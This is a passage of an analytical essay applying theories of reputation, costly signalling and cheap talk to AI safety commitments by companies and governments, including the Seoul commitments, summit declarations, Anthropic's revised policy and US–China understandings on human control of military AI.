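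The British and American AI institutes' memorandum came seven months before the Network, which looks like the recommended order. But the institutes published the results of their first joint test of an unreleased model only the day before the Network's first meeting. By then the members had little experience of exchanging AI tests, and they probably relied more on their older alliances and scientific ties.

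Washington and Beijing have no such history, and their truce has not moved towards looser accounting: it originally ran for a year but was extended by only two months. The two governments could begin with exchanges that are easy to compare and confirm, such as one accident report for another, or each side's test results for the same downloadable model. Even a long record of fair exchanges would not justify looser accounting for every promise. A government can wait for a late accident report, but it cannot risk discovering years later that its rival has been secretly training a model that both had agreed not to build.

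## Reputation for keeping AI commitments

A party that breaks a promise may lose the cooperation of the partner it cheated, as in tit for tat, and may also lose the trust of others who had no part in the deal. Keohane relied on both effects. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, use "reputation" only for the second effect, in which other parties lower their estimate of how reliably the offender keeps its promises and deal with it accordingly.

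A breach harms the offender only if someone notices it and tells others. They must then attribute it to something lasting about the offender, such as how little it values its word, rather than to bad luck, and turn down later bargains with it or demand better terms.

### What a breach reveals

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman modelled how observers draw such conclusions. In his account, a good reputation makes a state's promises more credible, so partners concede more in return for them. Each state will keep a promise only up to a certain cost, and observers estimate that limit from its past conduct. For example, they might think a state with a good reputation will bear a cost of up to 8, and one with a bad reputation up to 3.

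| Cost of keeping the promise | State with a good reputation (limit 8) | State with a bad reputation (limit 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A breach harms its reputation | A breach harms its reputation |
| 5 | A breach harms its reputation | Compliance improves its reputation |
| 12 | Compliance improves its reputation | Compliance improves its reputation |

A party's reputation changes only when it acts in a way others did not expect. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, points out that Iceland would earn no credit for honouring a treaty not to invade Lesotho. Likewise, a country in a civil war loses no reputation by neglecting an environmental treaty, because nobody expected its inspectors to work in a war zone. By the same reasoning, if everyone expects AI developers to abandon a safety promise once it threatens their lead, a developer that does so loses no reputation, however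 solemn the promise was.

### When reputation is enough

Guzman's argument can be reduced to a rule. A party concerned only with its own interests keeps a promise when

gain from the breach < chance of exposure × value of the cooperation it would lose.

If a party would gain 10 by breaking its promise, has a 0.5 chance of being exposed and would lose 60 if exposed, its expected loss is 30 and it complies. This assumes that all its partners react. If exposure would affect only a fifth of its dealings, the expected loss is 0.5 × 12 = 6, and the party breaks its promise. With these figures, reputation deters the party only if more than a third of its dealings are at risk.

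Downs and Jones argue that a breach normally affects only some of a state's agreements, though they don't estimate what share. In their example, a teenager makes a mess of a website. A neighbour who has just met him might also cancel a plan to let him look after the house, while one who has known him for years would conclude only that he is bad at programming. Governments judge one another in the same way. When the United States fell behind on its UN dues, NATO officials did not worry about its contributions to NATO, because they knew it had paid those.

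Downs and Jones expect a breach to affect another agreement only if similar events make both agreements hard to keep, as a recession does for many trade agreements, and the offender values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. Reputation therefore protects strong states the most from broken promises. If Washington broke a promise to a small member of the International Network, British officials might assume that it valued its agreements with them more, but other small members would have reason to worry.

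Guzman replies that separate reputations complicate the mechanism but do not make it irrelevant. If only conduct in trade affects a state's reputation in trade, each breach there damages that reputation more. Suppose 48 of the 60 units at stake come from trade and 12 from cooperation on AI safety. Breaching a trade agreement then carries an expected loss of 24, and breaching an AI agreement an expected loss of 6. A gain of 10 would tempt the state to break only the AI agreement. His reply successfully defends reputation as a general theory, but reputation still does little to protect AI commitments when a party's valuable dealings lie elsewhere, as they do for a company that makes safety promises but earns its money from sales.

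A record of keeping commitments can also mislead. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player keeps its word while the stakes are low, then uses the resulting trust to profit from a breach when they are high. A developer that has published every test report on time has shown that it will accept the burden of publishing, but its partners still do not know whether it would delay a model worth billions of dollars to keep a commitment.

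### Evidence from lending

Government borrowing provides some of the best evidence that reputation can lead parties to keep commitments that courts cannot easily enforce. Tomz (2007) studied three centuries of international lending, using archives in nine countries. He found that investors judged governments by their records and raised or lowered their opinion of borrowers that acted contrary to expectations. He found little evidence that creditors had forced governments to repay by threatening military action, imposing trade sanctions or jointly denying defaulters new loans.

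Later evidence mostly agrees. Eberhardt's *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default* compared explanations for defaults by developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2015. It found that reputation and events in other countries mattered most, while the evidence for punishment and domestic politics was weaker. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* reports that governments seemed to regain access to international markets faster after several of the crises that began with Russia's 1998 default than in earlier decades. This counts against exclusion from markets as the main penalty, but lenders can let a defaulter return and still charge it more interest. Finance & Development (2015) reports that defaulters pay far more extra interest than earlier research had suggested.

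Reputation works unusually well in lending. Everyone can see whether a borrower has paid, and a default on one loan is directly relevant to the next. Lenders can also punish a defaulter without sacrificing anything, because the higher interest they charge protects them. There is no similar market penalty for breaking an AI safety promise.

### Mercer's doubt

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer questioned whether states form reputations from one another's behaviour. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), he examined crises among the European powers before the First World War and asked whether a state that backed down acquired a reputation for weakness. He argued that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they welcome to its circumstances. So when an adversary backs down, officials think it had no choice and still expect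 it to stand firm next time.

Mercer was writing about the willingness to risk war. Downs and Jones, who study whether states keep agreements, accept his finding that a state can have several contradictory reputations, but not his conclusion that this finding undermines game theory. If his psychological account also applies to promises, cooperation between rivals will be harder. Chinese officials would attribute an American breach to American character, but years of American compliance to its convenience for Washington. The United States could then never build much of a good reputation in Beijing, so it would have little to lose by cheating.

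Those accused of breaking a commitment also influence how others explain the breach. Morse and Pratt (2019) argue that governments justify or contest alleged violations to limit the damage to their reputations. Even Sweden, which usually upholds human rights obligations, has offered a legally dubious defence. AI companies can defend themselves in the same way, especially when a promise is loosely worded.

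### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. Each company also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

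The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders played in assessing risks. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but were to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Each company's clearest obligation was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

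METR listed twelve published frameworks in March 2025. Ten came from the original signatories.

| Record by the Paris summit | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Already had a framework when they signed | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published one after signing | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published only a draft | xAI |
| Not on METR's list | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

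Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its own four days before the signing. The promise therefore required something new from thirteen companies, and six of them produced a finished framework by the deadline. (Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments later, account for METR's other two.)

Companies that fell short of their commitments suffered no obvious harm. Mistral, a French developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. The draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covered only future models. The company promised a revised version within three months but did not publish one until August 2025. In July it had released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, and researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the omission. Within a week of that release, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

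Harm to identifiable people brought a quicker response. After Grok produced sexualised images of real people in January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the platform where the images had spread. The authorities acted under rules on harmful content, which a missing safety framework would not have triggered.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

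Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. The company published a model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and name the outside testers.

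TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reports Google's answer that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The Seoul text sets no deadline for companies to report after a release and does not specify whether an experimental release counts. Google could therefore deny breaking its pledge, and a busy customer could not easily judge who was right.

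Google suffered little visible harm. It reported 400 million monthly users of its Gemini app in May 2025 and 650 million that October. The number might have grown faster without the complaint, but there is no sign that many customers left. In December, the British government announced a wider partnership with Google DeepMind, including more research with the AI Security Institute.

The law professor Rachel Brewster offers an explanation for such forgiveness that resembles Axelrod and Keohane's sanctioning problem. In *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), she argues that members of a climate treaty would harm the climate by shutting out a large polluter, and may do better to offer it help or easier terms. Britain's institute similarly needs access to Google's models more than it needs to punish the company, because cutting off contact would leave it knowing less about a leading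 developer.

The criticism may still have influenced Google's later conduct. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. But by then it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the AI Act's documentation duties had begun to apply, so reputation was not the only pressure.

### Scoring promises to the White House

The White House obtained an earlier set of commitments from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple the following year. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

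In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

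A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company might still protect its weights well but say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. This limits the study as a measure of conduct, but it also explains why the promise had so little force. If outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, the chance of exposure in the compliance rule is close to zero, and even a large potential loss does not deter companies from breaking the promise. No public evidence shows that a customer or government agency changed its purchases because of the scores.

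### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements in time. It removed that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors were racing ahead.

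Anthropic announced the change instead of quietly breaking the promise, and the new policy added regular public reports on the risks of its models. In Guzman's terms, however, observers still learned that the company would sacrifice less to keep a promise than its earlier policy had implied, and that it could withdraw a promise to make a large sacrifice before the sacrifice was required. The change is also in tension with the company's promise at Seoul not to develop models with intolerable risks. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, but it made the Seoul promise alongside fifteen other companies.

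Customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers. The company reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion in early April. Demand for its coding tools was growing so fast that a modest loss of trust might not have shown in these figures, but a large one probably would have.

In the same week it dropped the pause, Anthropic lost business with the government, its largest potential customer, for keeping a different commitment. The Defense Department wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Its Claude app then rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. The dispute was public and easy to follow, and some consumers apparently rewarded the company for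 keeping its word.

### Whether a company's breach harms its home state

Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's acts only if it directs, controls or adopts them, though it may have its own duty to prevent harm. An American company's breach could still hurt the US government's reputation with foreign officials when the government is not legally responsible, but by Downs and Jones's reasoning it should do so only if the breach helps those officials predict what the government itself will do.

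Other governments learn little about US reliability when a company breaks a voluntary promise to publish a report, since the US government never undertook to enforce it. The British parliamentarians accordingly addressed their complaint about Gemini to Google DeepMind, not to Washington. If the United States promised another government that its companies would test their models, a company's breach would show that Washington was unable or unwilling to control it. A partner might offer technical help to a government that lacked inspectors, but it would have reason to expect more breaches from one that had inspectors and ignored violations.

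Distrust of a state more clearly extends to its companies. In early 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on security grounds, and other governments imposed similar restrictions. They worried partly about what Chinese authorities could require a company to hand over. Even if DeepSeek kept every promise to its users, it could still struggle to remove that suspicion, because the relevant promise would have to come from the Chinese government.

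### Whether a new government starts afresh

Brewster objects that Guzman treats a state as one long-lived person, although governments decide whether to comply and often expect to leave office soon. Suppose a breach, if exposed, would do the country 6 units of harm a year for ten years, or 60 in total. A government that expects to last two more years may count only 12. With a 50% chance of exposure, its expected loss is 6, so it breaches for a gain of 10 and leaves most of the harm to its successor. Dictators may look further ahead when they feel secure, but one who fears a coup can be just as short-sighted.

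How much of a government's reputation its successor inherits depends on what foreign observers blame for the government's conduct. Brewster gives the example of the detention of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay under President George W. Bush. If observers blamed his administration's views, a new president with different views could repair the American reputation quickly. If they blamed voters, the country would have to elect more moderate leaders several times. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents wide discretion in wartime, repair might take decades of consistent practice or a change to the system.

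A fresh start therefore frees a new government from its predecessor's bad record, but it also gives partners less reason to rely on a good one. For example, if the present American government were 90% likely to keep an AI agreement, the opposition were 40% likely, and each had an even chance of winning the next election, the chance of compliance after the election would be 65%. The reversal of American AI policy in 2025 gave partners a reason to make this calculation, and a president's sincerity cannot remove their doubt about the next government.

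If foreigners blame the whole political system when the United States breaks a commitment, and no single president can change what they expect of the country, presidents have little reputational reason to comply. Brewster suggests that reputation in this case indicates how a state will behave but does not make it behave better.

### How strong the lever has been

So far, reputation has had a modest effect on when AI companies publish documents and little visible effect on decisions that require more sacrifice. It probably helped to produce several frameworks before the Paris summit, because the promise had a deadline and anyone could check whether it was met. None of the lapses described here led to a clear loss of customers or contracts. Reputation may also have prevented some lapses that nobody can observe, but some signatories would have kept their promises anyway.

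Researchers and legislators noticed several of these lapses within weeks, but they had little business with the companies to withdraw. The usual explanation for weak reputational pressure, that outsiders cannot see enough, therefore does not fit those cases. More transparency raises the chance of exposure, but this helps little if exposure threatens only a fifth of a company's dealings. In the earlier example, even certain exposure would raise the expected loss only from 6 to 12, slightly more than the gain of 10.

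Legislators can also penalize breaches. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework. The fine is small compared with the revenue from a leading model, so the law may have more effect by officially establishing that a breach occurred. Large customers could have a greater effect still by making their contracts depend on kept promises. If this put two-fifths of the company's dealings at risk instead of one-fifth, the expected loss would be 12 even with a 50% chance of exposure, the same as if exposure were certain and only one-fifth were at risk. If exposure were certain and two-fifths were at risk, the expected loss would be 24, far more than the 10 the company would gain from the breach.

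## When declarations and pledges carry information

Reputation helps a government judge a promise only when the other party has a record, and many AI promises are the first of their kind. A new promise can still be informative if a party that meant to break it would not have made it. For example, the owner of a sound used car can offer a warranty at little cost because the car will rarely need repairs, while the owner of a lemon would lose more on repairs than he gained from the higher price.

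A signal separates sincere from insincere parties only if it costs a sincere party less than being believed is worth, and would cost an insincere party more. If being believed is worth 10, and a pledge costs the sincere party 2 and the insincere party 12, the sincere party gains 8 by pledging and the insincere party would lose 2. Only the sincere party pledges, so others can believe the pledge. But if a communiqué costs either party only 1, both would gain 9 by issuing it if others believed it. Both would therefore issue it, and others would have no reason to believe it.

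An insincere party often gains more from being trusted than a sincere one. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two governments that distrust each other both defect and get 1 each. A government that wins its partner's trust and then cooperates gets 3, a gain of 2, but one that wins the same trust and then cheats gets 5, a gain of 4. To distinguish the two, a signal must reduce the sincere government's payoff by less than 2 and the insincere government's by more than 4.

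### Ways to make a promise costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty they will face only if they break their word, such as anger among voters. They sink costs when they spend money at the start, for example by mobilising troops.

As with reputation, a public promise constrains a government only if people are likely to notice a breach. If an insincere government would gain 10 from being believed but face a penalty of 15 if exposed, an 80% chance of exposure deters it because the expected penalty is 12. If vague wording reduces that chance to 20%, the expected penalty falls to 3, which is too small to deter it.

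A sunk cost that is the same for everyone can still help tell parties apart, because they expect different benefits. Two governments could each build a secure site for foreign inspectors at a cost of 6. One that intends to cooperate for years might value its partners' trust at 10, while one that expects inspectors to catch it cheating quickly might value that trust at only 4, in which case only the first would build the site.

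In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this makes war more likely because a leader who cannot back down may have to fight. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitments and costly signals as two of the main ways institutions might influence states. Joining an institution could show what a government already intended, or give it more to lose by changing its mind later.

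Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) added two more types of costly signal, installment costs and reducible costs. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Installment costs fall due over time, like the upkeep of a system for tracking AI incidents. Reducible costs fall due at the start, but the party can recover some of them through its later conduct. For example, if each party pays a deposit of 12 and gets 10 back for keeping its promise, the promise costs a sincere party 2 and an insincere one 12. Imbrie and colleagues gave the example of research that makes AI models easier to interpret, which is expensive at first but later helps the developer. In experiments, Quek found that all four types could make a promise more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when costs were low.

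Imbrie and colleagues also discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. The company gave up early customers, which a developer interested only in winning the race would have been reluctant to do. But outsiders could not easily tell how much of the delay was restraint and how much was ordinary work on an unfinished product.

### When cheap talk is enough

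A statement can be informative even if the speaker faces no penalty for making or breaking it, provided the speaker has no reason to mislead. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin described two properties that make a statement of intent believable. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true.

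The statement "We will use definition X" has both properties in the earlier game about defining an advanced AI model. A government that says X and then uses Y gets 0, so it has no reason to lie. A pledge to hold back a new model has neither property in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a government that plans to release early gains most when its rival believes the pledge.

Some situations fall between these two. For example, two governments might get 4 each if both hold back their models and 2 each if both release them. If only one releases, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A promise to hold back is self-committing here, because a government whose rival holds back gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by releasing. But a government that plans to release would make the same promise, since it gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival releases. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that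 the promise carries no information. Farrell and Rabin saw merit in his argument but suspected that talking would help anyway.

*Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) summarises a 1982 result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which is that communication can be more precise when the players' interests are more closely aligned. Crawford and Sobel's standard example can be adapted to the US–China incident channel. An incident has a severity from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the reporting government knows it. The other government wants the strength of its response to equal the severity, while the reporting government wants a response 10 points weaker. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants.

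Suppose a government reports an incident's severity on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants the other government's response to be 10 points below the true severity. An exact figure would not be credible, because the reporting government would understate it. The government can credibly use two grades, "minor" for anything below 70 and "severe" for anything above. The other government responds at the average of each grade, 35 or 85. For an incident of exactly 70, the reporting government wants a response of 60, which is equally far from both. It prefers 35 for anything less severe and 85 for anything more severe, so it has no reason to misreport the grade. If the governments' preferred responses differ by only 5 points, three grades are possible. If they differ by 25 or more, no report is informative. Washington and Beijing might therefore do better to agree on a few broad levels of alarm than to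 ask each other for detailed scores.

### The texts of four summits

The AI summit declarations are close to pure cheap talk. Governments could sign them without passing a law, and no signatory owed money or faced a penalty.

| Summit text | Who endorsed it | Who did not | Typical verbs | Money and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | 28 states and the EU, including the United States and China | No prominent refusal | Resolve, affirm, encourage | No money; an agreement to meet again |
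| **Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024** | 27 states and the EU | China, which attended | Recognise, encourage | No money; work on risk thresholds before Paris |
| **Paris statement, 2025** | About 60 states and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Affirm, recognise, acknowledge | No required payments; no review of signatories |
| **New Delhi Declaration, 2026** | Nearly 90 states and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | No prominent refusal | Recognise, take note | No required payments; voluntary initiatives |

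In the Bletchley Declaration, governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration showed that American and Chinese officials could endorse the same description of the danger, though it did not commit anyone to a particular safeguard. Cheap talk can convey this kind of information because neither government gains much from pretending to share a fear.

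The Seoul text came closest to a checkable promise because it set a deadline for work on risk thresholds. Missing that deadline provided information about the signatories that signing the text had not.

When signing a declaration commits a government to little, refusing can be more informative than signing. If half of all governments are sincere, and 95% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones sign, a signature raises the probability that a government is sincere only from 50% to 54%, while a refusal lowers it to 20%. But interpreting a refusal this way depends on knowing the reason for it. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain kept funding its AI institute, so it would have been wrong to read the refusal as indifference to AI's dangers. The American vice-president,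 JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech, which gave a clearer idea of what Washington opposed.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the head of its delegation told the same summit that the country rejected global governance of AI. The two positions were compatible because the declaration described its initiatives as voluntary. The number of endorsements roughly tripled between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, but the later signatories committed to no more than the earlier ones had, and to somewhat less on frontier risks.

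### Paying for an institute

A government that pays for an AI safety institute gives stronger evidence of its interest in safety than one that signs a declaration, partly because the institute has a lower net cost for a government that values its test results. If an institute costs 12, a government that values the results at 10 bears a net cost of 2, while one with no interest in safety gets nothing from them and bears the full 12. These are the costs in the opening example, so funding the institute distinguishes the two governments.

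Funding an institute no longer shows that a government is sincere if an insincere government could use the institute for something else. Experts who test whether a model can hack may also help build hacking tools. If that help is worth 8 to an insincere government, the institute's net cost falls to 4, less than the 10 the government gains from being believed. Foreign officials may therefore learn more from what the institute publishes and whom it admits to its tests than from its budget.

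Salaries are also an installment cost. A government that founded an institute to impress a summit can let it shrink afterwards, but other governments can see the cuts.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI contains obligations. Its parties "shall adopt or maintain" measures that protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, whereas the summit texts have governments "recognise" and "encourage". Parties must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have some way to oversee compliance at home.

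Negotiators left wide exceptions in the convention. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. For private companies that do not act on behalf of a public authority, each party can either apply the convention's main obligations or take other appropriate measures. The words "or maintain" also allow a government to comply through laws it already has.

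The United States, Britain, the EU, Israel and several smaller European states signed the convention when it opened for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. Signing commits a government to little. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify it, but it does not yet have to carry it out.

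Ratification demands more of a government than signing, since it may require the legislature's approval and new domestic rules. The convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council. Magliveras counted no ratifications after almost two years, which suggests that the signatures alone had made the convention look like a stronger signal than it was. The delay is only weak evidence of insincerity, however, because parliaments are slow even when governments mean what they sign.

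### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding".

The one-page accord sets out four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems, and have an internal team check those controls. It is also to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator and have an independent board committee receive the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. The companies say they are "committed to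 doing this" whether or not anyone requires it, and add that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

A promise of an outside audit is more specific than anything governments signed at the summits, and it could separate careful companies from careless ones if the careless ones expected to fail. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. A careless company can look for a lenient auditor, which makes the audit about as easy for it as for a careful one. The auditors also report to the company's board, so a foreign official or a customer may never learn what they found.

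According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), many developers already had internal safety teams. That part of the promise required nothing new from them. The law firm also lists Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, among the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. His agency can sue companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an auditor would therefore run some legal risk, and the accord may constrain it to that extent.

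### Two promises of human control

American and Chinese leaders have twice reached an understanding on keeping people in charge of military decisions. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

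The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent described their understanding in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three different promises from the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An automated decision to jam one drone's radio would break the first promise but probably not the other two.

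| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Trump and Xi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Any military decision, or only major actions, depending on the sentence |
| **Standard** | Human control | Human involvement |
| **American record** | Written White House statement | A cabinet member's interview |
| **Chinese record** | Official summary with the same point | Xi's general remark that AI must remain under human control |
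| **Monitoring** | None announced | None announced |

VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains the 2026 understanding. Xinhua reported that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks, but it did not mention military use or any agreement on the subject. The Straits Times noted just after the meeting that the American side had been slow to produce its own account. Frudd asked the White House about the understanding but had received no answer by the time *Bessent* (2026) was published.

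The governments could have put something in writing, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point joint declaration the same day. The White House and the Chinese and Russian foreign ministries each published similar versions of it, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). In Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the fourth point, on nuclear weapons, repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but does not mention AI or the human control over nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi had affirmed two years before. Although the declaration was published, it was not a strong promise. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin's remark that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

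Bessent may have described a real understanding even though the official records don't mention it. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's account of the May 2026 summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, which was among the most important issues between them. But his interview was one government's account of what another had agreed to. Beijing gave up nothing when he made the statement, and if Chinese commanders later automate a major operation, they will not contradict any Chinese document. Bessent also counted the understanding among the trip's main achievements, so he had a reason to describe it generously.

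Trump's remarks did little to clarify it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulation of AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him telling Asia-Pacific leaders on the day of the meeting that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The remarks can be reconciled, since he also spoke of moderate rules, but a Chinese official would learn little from them about what the American military will do.

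The 2024 statement was better evidence of a shared position because both governments published it. It was also narrow, since the White House wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times later described it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but a government could let AI analyse radar warnings or propose targets and still comply with the statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the statement had broken a seal and that the Chinese naturally saw American proposals for limits as a trap. If he is right, the statement was informative mainly because Beijing was willing to sign anything at all.

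Washington gave up little in 2024, since it had already promised in its nuclear policy to keep a human involved in such decisions. The 2026 understanding may not have required much change either. A Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But the US military has also been investing in autonomy. Frudd reports that in September 2026 it announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. The command could keep a person involved in every major operation, so creating it would not break the understanding, but spending is harder to reverse than a remark in an interview.

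### Perfect compliance with an easy promise

If both governments keep these promises, that may be weak evidence that the promises changed their behavior. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the general argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, had observed that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes breaches. They inferred that enforcement mattered less than clear rules and help for states that lacked the means to comply. Downs and colleagues replied that states may comply because most treaties require little more than what states would have done anyway.

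A treaty's depth is the difference between what it requires a government to do and what that government would do without it. If a government would test eight of every ten new AI models without an agreement, a treaty that requires eight will have perfect compliance and a depth of zero. If the treaty instead requires ten and the government tests nine, the government is in breach, but it tests one more model in every ten than it would have otherwise.

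Governments also have more to gain from cheating on deeper agreements. With the usual payoffs, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. A stricter agreement might raise the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4, but also raise the payoff from cheating from 5 to 9 and lower the cheated partner's payoff to −3. The required discount factor would then be (9 − 4) / (9 − 1), or 0.625. Downs and colleagues therefore expected deep agreements to need stronger punishment, and thought the good record of shallow agreements did not show whether governments could do without it.

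Their argument is hard to test because nobody observes what a state would have done without the treaty. Researchers have debated it using a rule of the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, and argued that a formal promise made a breach more damaging to their reputation.

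Jana von Stein answered in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the governments that accepted the article already differed from those that did not. The Fund's staff discouraged members from accepting it until they were likely to comply. After she accounted for differences that researchers could not measure directly, the article's effect was much smaller. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. Their method can match countries only on measured characteristics, while von Stein's depends on assumptions about unmeasured ones. The exchange gives good reason to think that selection inflates simple comparisons, but it does not show that treaties never constrain governments.

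Selection is useful to a government trying to judge its partners. Suppose that, of 100 governments, 40 would test frontier models even without a treaty and 60 would not. If 36 of the 40 and 6 of the 60 sign a testing treaty, 86% of the signatories will test, compared with 7% of the rest. The treaty has changed nobody's conduct, but a government that would have put the chance of testing at 40% for an unknown partner can put it at 86% for one that signed. Von Stein's criticism therefore weakens the claim that treaties make states behave better, but supports the claim that joining one can be an informative signal.

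AI declarations mostly don't show which governments would act on them, because nearly every government invited to sign one could do so while giving up almost nothing. Among companies, the three that had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit could sign most easily, so the pledge explains less of their later compliance.

### From soft promises to rules

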